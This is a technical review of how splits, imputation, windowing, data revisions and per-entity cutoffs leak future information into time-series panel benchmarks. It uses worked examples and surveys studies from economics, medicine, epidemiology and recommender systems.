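# Time-series benchmarks with many entities: how splits, imputation and windowing leak future values into training

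## What these benchmarks measure and what counts as leakage

A panel is a dataset that follows many units, called entities, through time, such as hospital patients with hourly vital signs, jet engines with sensor logs, shops with daily sales, or counties with weekly case counts. To compare forecasting methods, researchers often turn a panel into a benchmark by training a model on the early part of the data, having it predict the later part, and reporting the average error. This score is used to estimate how well the model would have done had someone been running it at the time, which nobody can observe directly. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) describes a backtest, the version of this exercise common in finance, as a claim about a decision that nobody made.

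Leakage is the use, in training or as input, of information that would not be available when the model is deployed. *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, described it as information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In a panel, leakage is easy to introduce by accident because whoever builds the benchmark has the whole history at once, and an ordinary data file does not mark which rows a forecaster could have had on a given day.

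### A panel of two shops

The table below shows daily sales for two shops. The record for shop B on 3 May is missing.

| Date | Shop A | Shop B | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 20 | 51 | training |
| 2 May | 22 | 49 | training |
| 3 May | 21 | missing | training |
| 4 May | 25 | 55 | training |
| 5 May | 24 | 54 | training |
| 6 May | 27 | 58 | training |
| 7 May | 26 | 57 | test |
| 8 May | 29 | 60 | test |

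The cutoff is the time that separates training data from test data, here the close of business on 6 May. This table uses a shared cutoff, meaning one date for every entity, while other benchmarks cut each series at its own point. The forecast origin is the time at which the model makes a prediction, and the horizon, h, is the number of future steps it predicts from there. In this example, h = 2 and the model reads the latest w = 3 values. Sliding windows, cut repeatedly along the series, each contain three inputs followed by the two values to predict. The stride is the number of steps between the starts of successive windows.

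With a stride of one day, shop A's first window has inputs from 1 to 3 May, its origin on 3 May, and targets on 4 and 5 May. The next window has its origin on 4 May and targets on 5 and 6 May. The test window has inputs from 4 to 6 May, its origin on 6 May, and targets on 7 and 8 May. A researcher could fit a separate model to each shop or one global model to the pooled windows of both. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that a global model learns its parameters from all the series, while each forecast uses only the past of its own series.

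Four error measures account for most of the scores in this literature:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so a few large misses dominate it.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, which puts it back in the units of the data.
- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a miss, whatever its sign.
- Area under the curve (AUC, also AUROC) is for yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

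The usual baseline is the persistence forecast, which repeats the last value in the window. From 6 May it predicts 27 for shop A on both test days. The actual values are 26 and 29, so the MSE is 2.5, the RMSE about 1.6 and the MAE 1.5.

### The admissibility test

A benchmark avoids leakage if every input was known at its forecast origin and everything used in training was known at the cutoff. The training condition covers targets, filled-in values, the constants that rescale the data, and settings the researcher chose by looking at results.

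Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, call the two requirements input-time integrity and parameter-time integrity. Let a(x) be the time at which the value x became available. A window with origin t may use x as an input only if a(x) ≤ t, and training with cutoff c may use x only if a(x) ≤ c. A value computed from other values takes the latest availability time among them, whatever date its row carries. Fonseca builds a formal system around this rule and gives an equivalent condition, that changing any value that became available after the origin must not change the forecast.

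Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose someone fills shop B's gap on 3 May with the next day's value, 55 (a backward fill). The second condition holds because all the numbers predate the cutoff. The first fails because the filled value for 3 May depends on sales on 4 May. As a result, the window with its origin on 3 May has 55 as both its last input and its first target.

For shop A's window with its origin on 5 May, the inputs are all fine, but the targets are the values of 6 and 7 May. Because 7 May is after the cutoff, the window cannot go into training.

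The second condition is stricter than keeping the test targets out of training. Some models predict only the value h steps ahead. With daily data and h = 2, the training row with its origin on 5 May has the target of 7 May, and the first test row, with its origin on 6 May, has the target of 8 May. The targets don't overlap, but the 7 May value was not yet known on 6 May. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on an open-source forecasting app, gives the general case, in which the last training rows have targets dated up to h − 1 steps after the first test origin. The app can drop those rows, but only if the user tells it to.

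Some reuse of past values is legitimate even though it looks suspicious. The test window above takes its three inputs, the values of 4 to 6 May, from the training period, where each also served as a training target. This breaks neither condition, because a real forecaster would have had all three values on 6 May and would have had good reason to use them. Chen and colleagues do the same: their test forecasts begin in January 2001, and each uses a history of returns that goes back to January 1994. When the forecast origin moves forward, yesterday's target likewise becomes today's input, and a later round of training may use it too if the new cutoff falls after it.

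### Why look-ahead and contamination have different effects

Look-ahead is leakage in which an input contains values from after its own forecast origin, as in shop B's filled gap. Train-test contamination is leakage in which test values, or near copies of them, influence training. Usage varies, and Fonseca calls both look-ahead bias, but they affect scores differently.

A simple example shows how look-ahead affects training. Suppose a series consists of independent draws around a fixed mean with variance σ², and the forecast horizon is one step. Without leakage, the best forecast is the mean, with an MSE of σ². Now suppose the last input was missing in a share p of the training windows, and imputation filled it with the next value, which is the target. The last input then equals the target in those windows and is unrelated to it in the rest. A linear regression of the target on the last input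 therefore finds a slope of p instead of zero, so the model learns to rely on the last value even though it doesn't help predict the next one.

The effect on the reported error depends on the test data. If the test inputs are clean, the shortcut only adds noise, and the MSE rises to σ²(1 + p²). If the test inputs contain the same share of filled gaps, the squared error averages (1 − p)²σ² in those windows and (1 + p²)σ² in the others, which gives an overall MSE of σ²(1 − p²). With p = 0.3, the first benchmark reports an error 9% above what a model without leakage would get, and the second an error 9% below. The first score correctly describes the damaged model, but the second makes the same model look better than any model without leakage could be.

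Real series are rarely patternless. Look-ahead in training does less harm when the last value is the best guide to the next, but look-ahead in the test data inflates scores no less. If shop B's gap had fallen in a test window, the backward fill would have improved the score of even the persistence forecast, which learns nothing from training. With the backward fill, it predicts 55 for both days against outcomes of 55 and 54, for an MSE of 0.5. With the gap filled by the last earlier observation, 49, the MSE is 30.5.

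Contamination works through the model's parameters. If the window with its origin on 5 May is included in training, the model is trained to predict shop A's sales on 7 May, then tested on that same figure with nearly identical inputs. A flexible enough model can partly reproduce the answer from memory. Inspecting the test windows won't reveal the problem, because their inputs contain no future values. The model has trained on a little more data and may forecast as well in live use as one trained without the contamination, but its test score overstates its accuracy because the values it remembers won't recur.

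Contamination, meaning training on data from after the forecast origin, can help or hurt a model's forecasts, depending on how much of the later data is worth remembering. Chen and colleagues tested this with five time-series foundation models, which are trained once on a large collection of series and then reused on new ones. Each comes in annual versions, trained on financial data up to the end of a given year. They kept the input history fixed and changed only the version. For US stock returns, contaminated versions had a higher mean squared error than the clean version in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. Adding a year of data from before the origin lowered the average loss, measured relative to that of a simple historical average, by 0.72 percentage points. Adding the next year's data, which crossed the origin, raised it by 5.65 points. With a worldwide training set, the median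 effect slightly favoured the later versions.

That is good evidence against assuming that every contaminated score is inflated, but weaker evidence about an ordinary panel benchmark. These models trained on daily returns of single firms and then forecast monthly returns of whole markets, so the exact test answers were never among their training targets, whereas shop A's 7 May figure would be. As Chen and colleagues insist, breaking the second condition is still a violation whether the score rises or falls.

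Pretrained models also make contamination harder to rule out, because the person running the benchmark did not choose the training data. *TSFMAudit* (2026), a method for auditing such models, counts a test sample as contaminated if its series appears anywhere in the pretraining data, and reports the contaminated share of a dataset as a number from 0 to 1. This definition ignores dates, whereas the admissibility test would let a model train on the early years of a series and forecast the later ones.

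### When a value became known

This report has so far treated the date on a row as the date on which someone could have read it, but the two often differ. Fonseca separates a datum's reference time, the instant it describes, from its availability, the moment it becomes knowable. Only availability matters for the leakage test. In an example from Hewamalage and colleagues, a model that forecasts one day ahead from summary statistics of the whole current day cannot run before midnight. If the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they first see it on the day it predicts, so it is in effect a same-day forecast and the benchmark has scored it at the wrong horizon.

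In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from one American hospital. The codes describe conditions that arose during the stay, but the hospital finalises them only after discharge, so they would not be available for a prediction made during the stay. Three standard models reached AUCs between 0.971 and 0.976, and the codes that raised the predicted risk most included cardiac arrest and brain death.

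The study split the admissions by date and removed from the test set any patient who also appeared in training, but this did not prevent the leak, which was in the inputs. It also reviewed 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission from MIMIC data, and found that 37 of them (40%) used such codes. It does not show how much the codes improved those 37 studies' results, because most models have other inputs as well and the models were not rerun.

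They advise dating each input by when the record system stored it. A "present on admission" flag is no substitute, because coders assign it after they have assigned the codes. For targets, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, recommend extracting both the storage time and the clinical time, and using the clinical time to define the outcome. For example, an acute kidney injury should be dated from when the nurse drew the blood sample, even if the laboratory filed the result much later.

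Revisions raise the same problem, since a published figure may change months later. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for strict reconstruction of the data, including revisions, as they stood at each date. This is possible only if someone kept the old versions. MIMIC holds only the final codes and no log of changes, so the only safe options are to leave the codes out or use those from earlier admissions. Ramadan and colleagues warn that disputes with insurers can alter even the earlier codes.

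### Kapoor and Narayanan's classes of leakage

The most widely used catalogue of leakage covers far more than time series. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort it into three classes with eight types in all:

- The training and test data are not cleanly separate. There may be no test set at all, the researcher may have preprocessed both parts together or selected features on both, or the same records may appear in each.
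- The model uses features it should not have, such as a drug for high blood pressure as a predictor of high blood pressure.
- The test set does not come from the distribution the scientific claim is about. Here the types are temporal leakage, dependence between training and test samples (the same patient in both, say), and a biased choice of test cases.

Most train-test contamination in a panel belongs to the first class or to temporal leakage. Look-ahead inside a training window, like shop B's filled gap, doesn't fit neatly into any class, but illegitimate features is the closest. On their account, whether having the same entity in both training and test data counts as leakage depends on the claim. It does if the claim is about new patients, but need not if the claim is about the future of patients already in the data.

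The boundaries of leakage are disputed. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) argues that a biased choice of test cases is an evaluation flaw rather than leakage, because no knowledge passes from the test data into training. This argument has merit and is consistent with the admissibility test, since a test set of unusually easy patients can meet both conditions and still give misleading results.

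The catalogue came with a survey of reviews in which researchers had looked for such errors in their own fields. The 2022 preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reported 329 affected papers in 17 fields, and the 2023 journal version reported 294, also in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's page of the same title had 648 papers in 30 fields as of May 2024, its most recent date. The preprint counted all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, while the running list counts 16.

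The AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total of about 650 papers a vast underestimate, which seems likely, since most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code. But the list doesn't show how common leakage is in panel forecasting, because only four of its 41 reviews, in software engineering, IT operations, political science and law, record temporal leakage.

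## Choosing between a split by time and a split by entity

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, whether the same entities may appear in both training and test data depends on the claim being made, so the choice of split starts with what the benchmark is meant to measure. A retailer may want forecasts for the shops it already runs or for shops that haven't opened yet. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, likewise defines leakage in terms of the prediction time, the target population and the intended use.

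Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, distinguish two aims. Sequential forecasting predicts later outcomes for units already in the data, for instance to warn counties of a coming recession. Cross-sectional prediction estimates an outcome for units where nobody measured it, over the years in which other units have data. For example, a statistics office that collects inflation figures only in large areas might want a model to estimate the rest. A third aim is to forecast outcomes for entities with no history. *TMAML* (2026) proposes a method for this "cold-start" problem and defines a cold entity as one with no observations at the forecast origin.

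### The four splits, and a fifth that combines two

Cerqua and colleagues illustrate the options with a toy panel of 20 counties in five states over seven years, which makes 140 rows.

- Random rows: the researcher shuffles all 140 county-years and holds some out. In their diagram, county 7 supplies training rows for every year except year 5, which goes into the test set. The model trains on the county's own years 4 and 6, and on what happened to other counties in year 5.
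- Random entities: whole counties go into either training or test. The model never trains on a test county, but it does train on the test years, so it can pick up a trend or a nationwide slump from the other counties.
- Random groups of entities: whole states go into one side or the other. The test years still leak, but neighbouring counties no longer reveal anything about a test county.
- Time: the first five years are for training and the last two for testing. Every county appears on both sides, and no training row comes from the test years.

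A fifth option, the combined split, holds out both entities and later years, so no test row shares a county or period with any training row.

A simple model shows what each split gives away. Suppose an outcome is the sum of four independent parts: a level shared by the entity's group (variance G), the entity's own deviation from it (variance U), a shock common to everyone in that period (variance L) and noise (variance E). Suppose also that the training set is large enough to pin down any part that occurs in it, and that nothing else helps to predict the outcome. The expected squared error is then:

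| Split | Parts the model can learn | Expected MSE | Aim it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | group, entity, period | E | filling scattered gaps afterwards |
| Random entities | group, period | E + U | unmeasured entities in measured groups |
| Random groups | period | E + U + G | unmeasured groups |
| Time | group, entity | E + L | the future of known entities |
| Combined, by entity | group | E + U + L | the future of new entities |

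The row split gives the lowest error in every case. It suits someone who wants to estimate a lost record long after the event, such as shop B's sales on 3 May. Cerqua and colleagues reject it outright for both sequential forecasting and cross-sectional prediction. The arithmetic supports them, since the reported error omits L for a forecaster and at least U for a mapper.

The table overstates U for most forecasting models. These models receive the entity's recent values as inputs and can estimate its level from them without having trained on that entity, which reduces U, sometimes to almost zero.

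### The county experiment

To measure the leaks on real data, Cerqua and colleagues assembled a panel of 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019, or 61,160 county-years. One task was to predict the log of personal income per person. The other was to predict whether that income fell in a given year, which they call a recession. Recessions occurred in 15% of county-years. Fifteen predictors covered wages, employment, unemployment benefits, population structure, births, deaths and migration, each with its values from one and two years earlier.

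The authors then varied five things: the split, whether the inputs included same-year predictor values, whether they included past outcomes, whether the test sets were the same size, and the algorithm. The algorithms were Random Forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and a plain logistic or linear regression. Each task had a forecasting version, a cross-sectional version and a forecasting version for 2009 alone, the year of the Great Recession. This produced 480 models. For the main forecasting runs, the time split kept 2016 to 2019 for testing. The algorithms ran on fixed settings, so tuning could not add a leak, but any cross-validation would also require choosing a split.

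A forecasting run counts as leaky here if it used a random row split, same-year predictors or both. On the recession task, Random Forest averaged an AUC of 0.759 over the leaky runs and 0.708 over the clean ones. On the income task, leakage lowered XGBoost's mean squared error by more than 17%. For 2009 alone, Random Forest's average AUC was 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without, which is worse than guessing. Logistic regression did not follow this pattern. Its AUC was around or below 0.5 in the runs over all years, and in 2009 it did better with clean data than with a random split. The paper attributes this to the rarity of recessions in the data and advises against reading much into it.

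A common shock widens the gap between the two errors because a forecaster with only past data cannot predict it, while a row split puts hundreds of examples of it in the training set. In the simple model above, a shock of size s adds s² to the squared error of a time-split forecast and nothing to that of a row-split forecast. With noise of variance 1, a shock of 0.5 gives errors of 1.25 for the time split and 1 for the row split, while a shock of 3 gives errors of 10 and 1. The gap therefore depends on the size of the shock relative to ordinary variation. This fits the income task, where the advantage from leakage in 2009 was about the same as in other years because the slump moved log income little.

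The fall from 0.692 to 0.442 also comes from a difference in which years the test sets cover. Under the time split, the 2009 test set contains only 2009. Under the random split, the full-size test set has 4,710 rows, more than there are counties, so it must include other years. A model that has learned that 2009 was a bad year can then raise its AUC by ranking 2009 rows above the rest, without predicting which counties will suffer most. This is a leak, but it also makes the random split an easier test. Half of the runs used test sets of equal size, which does not by itself give them the same mix of years.

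A similar problem affects an Italian application of the same framework. Rosseti, Caravaggio and colleagues (2026) predicted regional health spending from 1997 to 2019 in *A study on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression*, using only predictors from one and two years earlier. Their method searches for a formula that fits the data, and they ran it 100 times per split. For public spending, the average R² (the share of variance in the test outcomes that the predictions explain) was 0.85 with a random split and 0.20 when they trained on data up to 2013 and tested on later years. For private spending, it was still 0.76 under the time split. However, the average percentage error was lower under the time split.

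Both results can hold because R² measures errors relative to the spread of the test outcomes. Shuffled rows span 23 years, including the fast growth of the early 2000s, whereas recovery plans and budget ceilings later kept public spending fairly steady. Some of the drop to 0.20 therefore probably comes from steadier spending in the test years, but a reader who saw only R² would attribute all of it to leakage.

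### Same-year predictors

The averages for the county experiment pool three kinds of leaky run. Separating them by averaging the runs in the paper's appendix, four to a cell, gives these AUCs for the recession task:

| Split | Same-year predictors | Random Forest, all years | XGBoost, all years | Random Forest, 2009 | XGBoost, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | no | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
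| Time | yes | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Random rows | no | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Random rows | yes | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Over all years, neither leak adds much alone, but together they add 0.08 for XGBoost and 0.10 for Random Forest. This is probably because same-year figures, such as the share of income from unemployment benefits, indicate what kind of year it is, which helps only a model trained on other counties in that year. In 2009 the split matters far more than the predictors. A model trained only on earlier years gained almost nothing from the 2009 figures, because its training data included no such recession.

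Same-year predictors have only a small effect under a time split, but they still break the rule that inputs must be known at the forecast origin. Someone forecasting 2014 income does not yet have the 2014 unemployment figures, and a prediction made after they arrive is no longer a forecast. The outcome may also have caused the predictor, as when a recession drives up benefit payments. Cerqua and colleagues add that researchers should never use a mechanical transformation of the outcome as a predictor, such as this year's income level when predicting this year's income growth.

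Their rule for forecasting is to use only predictors that are lagged by at least one period or never change. It is a good default for county statistics but too strict for other panels. *TMAML* separates observed inputs, which become available only at time t, from known inputs, which are fixed in advance for every future step. Public holidays and discounts scheduled months ago are known inputs, so a sales model may use them for the day it predicts. The rule can also be too lax, because many official series appear months late and a one-year lag helps only if last year's figures are already out at the forecast origin. In both cases, whether a model may use a value depends on the date it became available.

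In cross-sectional prediction, predictors from the same year as the target are legitimate, because the year is over and a county without an income figure may well have an unemployment figure.

### Entities the model has never trained on

For cross-sectional prediction, Cerqua and colleagues compared random rows, held-out counties and held-out states, all with lagged predictors and lagged outcomes. They report that every model except logistic regression scored better on the leakier splits. The results in their appendix are less consistent. Random Forest's AUC on the recession task averaged 0.75 with random rows, 0.75 with held-out counties and 0.71 with held-out states, and its best single run used held-out counties. XGBoost's AUC was 0.72 with random rows and about 0.70 with either counties or states held out. On the income task, the average MSE was 0.055 for random rows, 0.055 for held-out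 counties and 0.066 for held-out states.

Keeping a test county out of training made little difference to the error, probably because the model could infer the county's income level from its lagged income. Keeping its whole state out raised the error by a fifth. Counties in one state share industries, laws and shocks, so a model trained on other counties in the state learns a good deal about the test county.

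Whether that is a leak depends on where the unmeasured counties are. If they are scattered among measured ones, the model will also have the neighbours' figures in real use, so the county split gives a fair estimate. If whole states lack data, the state split gives a fair estimate. Cerqua and colleagues warn that outcomes are seldom missing at random, so a score from measured units can overstate how well the model does on unmeasured ones, where nobody can check it.

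In other panels, accuracy drops much more on new entities. Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Improving performance of spatio-temporal machine learning models using forward feature selection*, modelled air temperature in Antarctica and soil moisture on an American farm. When they split the rows at random, R² was 0.90 for temperature and 0.92 for moisture. At locations outside the training data, it was 0.24 and 0.49. They traced the gap to variables that led the model to overfit particular places. When they chose variables by performance at held-out locations, R² at new locations rose to 0.47 and 0.55. Activity recognition from body-worn sensors raises the same issue, since a device has to work on people who were not in the training data.

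The right unit to hold out is sometimes not the obvious one. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) studies models that predict when programmers will remove a line of code. It scores them by concordance, which is roughly the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two lines will be removed first. Concordance was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they split by the commit (the batch of changes) that added them, and 0.72 when they tested forward in time. Lines from the same commit tend to last a similar length of time, and a file split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Splitting by repository gave the lowest scores, but it measures transfer to unfamiliar projects, which was not the aim.

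### Known entities on both sides of a time split

Under a time split, every county appears in both training and test. Cerqua and colleagues list this as cross-sectional leakage, but argue that it does no harm in sequential forecasting, where the aim is to forecast those same counties and their past values are available. The argument is sound, and under the admissibility test this is not a leak, because the earlier rows were known at the cutoff.

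Hendel (2026) tested this experimentally in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, using models that predicted whether intensive care patients would have sepsis recorded within 12 hours. Hendel held the test hours fixed and replaced some of the training rows with other hours from the test patients. When those hours came at random from the whole stay, the AUC rose by 0.151 for a model using forward-filled missing values and by 0.034 for one using raw values. When they came only from before the test hours, with their 12-hour outcomes already settled, the AUC changed by −0.007 and −0.004, respectively.

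The overlap was harmless, but this test could hardly have shown a benefit. Patients who had already developed sepsis had no test hours left, so for any patient in the test set, every earlier hour that qualified for training was a negative example.

Hendel's results for hard drives and mortgages are weaker evidence for the other side than they first appear. A cutoff at the 80th percentile of the dates left 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans with records both before and after it. Including the test units in training raised the AUC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages, even though training used only records from before the cutoff. But every record of a drive that ever failed was labelled positive, including records from long before the failure. The label on a training row could therefore depend on a failure after the cutoff, which violates the admissibility test, and a model could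 predict a drive's label by recognising the drive.

### The price of the combined split

Anyone who needs forecasts for new entities needs the combined split, but it discards much of the data. In the county panel, two years of lags leave 18 usable years, or 55,044 rows. Holding out a fifth of the counties and the last four years leaves 34,244 rows for training and 2,448 for testing. The other 18,352 rows, a third of the panel, are unused because each shares either its county or its year with the test set. A plain time split would train on 42,812 rows and test on 12,232.

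The combined split also makes the task harder, by U in the simple model, whether or not that extra difficulty will arise in use. Cerqua and colleagues mention this split only in a footnote, where they say it may be too restrictive for the research goal and is likely to give poor predictive performance. They are right for a benchmark about known counties, because a low score could lead someone to reject a model that would have worked.

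Splitting by both time and entity discards data, which matters most in small panels. *LETS Forecast* (2025) used this split on the ETT datasets, a standard forecasting benchmark of seven series from an electricity transformer. The models trained on the early part of three series and predicted the late part of three others, leaving the seventh unused. All seven series are measurements of the same machine, so this test is less demanding than forecasting an unobserved entity.

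In panels where entities come and go, a model split by time can also be tested on new entities by dropping the returning ones from the test set, which removes no training data. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model*, predicted positive blood cultures at a Chinese hospital, training on 32,491 admissions from 2022 and 2023 and testing on 11,898 from 2024. They then dropped every 2024 admission of a patient who had appeared in the training years, which left 10,785. The AUC went from 0.798 to 0.791, a change well within the uncertainty of either figure. Returning patients made up only 9% of the test admissions, so the overall score could not have moved far, and the result is weak evidence of how strongly the model relied on recognising them. It does give the hospital a figure for new patients with little extra work. The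 method fails in a balanced panel like that of the counties, where dropping the returning entities would empty the test set.

### Figures that change after publication

Later revisions leak through any split, however careful. Statistical offices revise old figures as late reports come in, methods improve or classifications change.

*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) examines a result that Aygün and colleagues published in *Nature*. They reported that an AI system that writes its own forecasting programs beat the official US ensemble at predicting COVID-19 hospital admissions across 52 states and territories in the 2024/25 season. Its weighted interval score, which measures the error of forecasts given as ranges, was 11% lower. The ensemble's forecasters had worked in real time with each week's provisional counts, while the AI system's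 retrospective forecasts used the consolidated counts from after the season.

Bracher and Funk sorted the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the last count before the forecast later changed. Where it changed by at most 1%, the two methods did equally well. Where it changed by more than a quarter, the AI system's error was 31% lower. Nine cases with the largest revisions produced a fifth of the total advantage. The AI system also led by 8% where the count changed by between 1% and 5%, so the pattern is not smooth, but the trend is hard to explain without the leak. Bracher and Funk attribute virtually the whole gain to it. The following season, a revised version of the system submitted its forecasts in real time and topped the leaderboards for all three diseases, so the method may well be good even though the retrospective score was wrong.

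The usual remedy is to work from vintages, snapshots of the data as they stood at each forecast origin. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps a collection of them for the US economy. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, points out that even within one vintage, the older rows have gone through many revisions and the latest rows through few. A model therefore trains mostly on heavily revised figures and then receives lightly revised ones as its inputs. One answer is to train on early releases as well, so that the row for 2010 contains the 2009 figure as it stood in 2010.

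Cerqua and colleagues recommend vintages too, but used revised income data in their own experiment. They reason that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis changes old figures because its definitions and methods improve, not because of what happened later. That makes a large leak unlikely. Using revised data still fails the admissibility test, because nobody forecasting 2009 could have used a figure revised in 2018.

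If nobody kept the old versions of the data, the remaining option is to issue forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. Bracher and Funk prefer this for epidemic forecasting even where archives exist. It rules out leaks from later revisions, but each result takes a season.

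## Setting the cutoff date when entities cover different periods

A time split was easy to define for the county panel because every county has data for the same 20 years. In most panels, entities cover different periods because, for example, shops open and close, patients arrive on different days, or users join and leave. Benchmark builders often cut each series at its own point, such as 80% of its length. This per-entity chronological split puts each entity's training data before its test data, but a global model can still train on one entity's data from dates in another entity's test period.

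### Two entities with different cuts

Suppose entity A has data for 2018 to 2022 and entity B for 2020 to 2024. If each series is split at 80% of its length, A's training data ends in 2021 and its test year is 2022, while B's training data ends in 2023 and its test year is 2024. A global model trains on both series, so its forecast of A's 2022 values relies on B's values from 2022 and 2023, which were not available at the end of 2021. The forecast for B has no such leak because all the training data predates 2024. In a larger panel too, only the tests on entities with the latest cutoff are free of this leak. Fitting a separate model to each entity avoids the problem, since A's model then never trains on B.

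The simple model used earlier to compare splits shows how much the leak can improve A's score. Without the leak, the expected squared error for A's 2022 is E + L, where E is the variance of the noise and L is the variance of the common shock. If k other entities have 2022 in their training data, each of those values contains the shock plus its own noise, and the best estimate of the shock from all k reduces the error to E + LE/(E + kL). If L and E are both 1, the expected error is 2 without the leak, 1.5 when only B's 2022 is in the training data, and 1.09 when ten other entities' 2022 values are.

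The model can use the leak only if it can connect B's 2022 with A's. A calendar feature such as the year makes that connection directly. Without one, the model may infer the period from the input window, because series that react to the same events tend to look alike around those events.

### Madrid's metro and the S&P 500

Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) measured this effect on counts of metro, bus, road and train use in Madrid throughout 2024, in an experiment that Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. They used the metro as the test series and kept it out of training entirely. They trained one model on the other series up to a common cutoff, and another on the same series up to the end of the metro's test period. The second model's mean absolute error on the metro was 43% lower, at 248.24 compared with 439.14.

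This setting was close to ideal for the leak because nearly all the training series moved with the metro. The data also covered a single year, so the model with the common cutoff had no earlier example of the test months. Part of the 43% may therefore reflect ordinary seasonality, which the model could have learned legitimately from a longer history.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether the leak persists when the correlated series are a small part of the training data. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, of which 477 came from two public collections with no financial data and seven were stock indices: Bovespa, CAC 40, DAX, Dow Jones, FTSE 100, Nikkei 225 and TSX. The indices ended in December 2019 in the clean version of the training data and in December 2020 in the leaky version, which therefore included the Covid crash. The test series was the S&P 500 in 2020, which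 neither version included. About 1,600 of the more than 205,000 training observations were leaked values.

Over ten random seeds, the average error up to 1 May 2020 was about 190 for the leaky version and 217 for the clean one. The leaky version did better in eight of the ten runs, by up to 37%. Its average gain of 27 points had a standard error of about 10, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the size of the effect is uncertain. After 1 May the averages were almost the same, at 108.7 and 108.3, but the leaky version's results varied almost twice as much from seed to seed. It was better by more than 25% in three runs and worse by more than 25% in three others.

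Some of the seven indices were closer to the test series than others. The Dow Jones tracks 30 large companies in the same American market, so it nearly duplicates the S&P 500, and the experiment did not test what happens without it. Meyer and colleagues expect large pretrained models to be more susceptible to this leakage, since they can memorise more and are more likely to have trained on something correlated with any given test series. They acknowledge that nobody knows how large the effect is in such models.

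### When each user's last item is the test

Recommender systems have the same problem on a larger scale. The entity is a user, the series is the list of items the user has bought, watched or rated, and the task is to predict the next item. The usual test, leave-one-out, is a per-entity chronological split with a test length of one. It holds out each user's last item and trains on everything else.

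Users stop at very different times, so one user's last item may date from 2012 and another's from 2019. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, a 2022 paper, recommends giving the model only the data a live system would have had at the time of the test item. In its example with three users, the model would have four interactions at one such time, three by one user and one by another. Leave-one-out would also give it later interactions.

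This leak is easy to miss because each user's own history stays in order. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, explain how it arises through other users. If users A and B liked the same items, and B and C liked the same items, a model learns that A and C are similar. It may then recommend to A a product that C bought, even one released years after A's last purchase.

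To measure the effect, they took ten years of data from each of four datasets and tested on users whose last item fell in year 5. They first trained on data up to the end of that year, then added years 6 to 10 one at a time, retuning the model for each run. The table shows the lowest and highest change in hit rate across the five additions, relative to the run with no later years. The hit rate is the share of test cases in which the held-out item was among the model's top 20 recommendations.

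| Dataset | BPR | NeuMF | LightGCN | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-25M (films) | −8.0% to +2.3% | −4.1% to +0.9% | −3.8% to +11.1% | −5.3% to +17.2% |
| Yelp (businesses) | −17.8% to +9.2% | −6.1% to +18.3% | −0.3% to +10.8% | −13.6% to +1.9% |
| Amazon music | +19.3% to +37.2% | +39.6% to +65.6% | 0% to +22.8% | −5.4% to +3.3% |
| Amazon electronics | +6.4% to +22.9% | −38.1% to +14.3% | −9.7% to +22.4% | −7.5% to +62.5% |

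In 12 of the 16 cells, future data raised accuracy in some runs and lowered it in others. Model rankings also changed with the amount of future data, and Ji and colleagues conclude that comparing models under this kind of leakage is meaningless.

Future data probably help models in some ways and hurt them in others. Models can learn from future data which items go together, and the training set becomes much larger, growing from about 18,000 interactions to 114,000 for Amazon music. But future data also change which items look popular and lead models to recommend items that did not yet exist, which can never be hits. With all the later years included, such items made up about 12% of SASRec's recommendations on Amazon music. Some of the variation in the table may also be noise, since the two Amazon test sets had only 829 and 652 users.

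Leave-one-out remains the norm in sequential recommendation. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 75 papers on the subject from three leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and found that 77% used leave-one-out while only 7% combined a shared cutoff with next-item prediction. Readers also can't always tell which split a paper used. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 517 papers in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* and found that splits with similar names can involve different experimental conditions.

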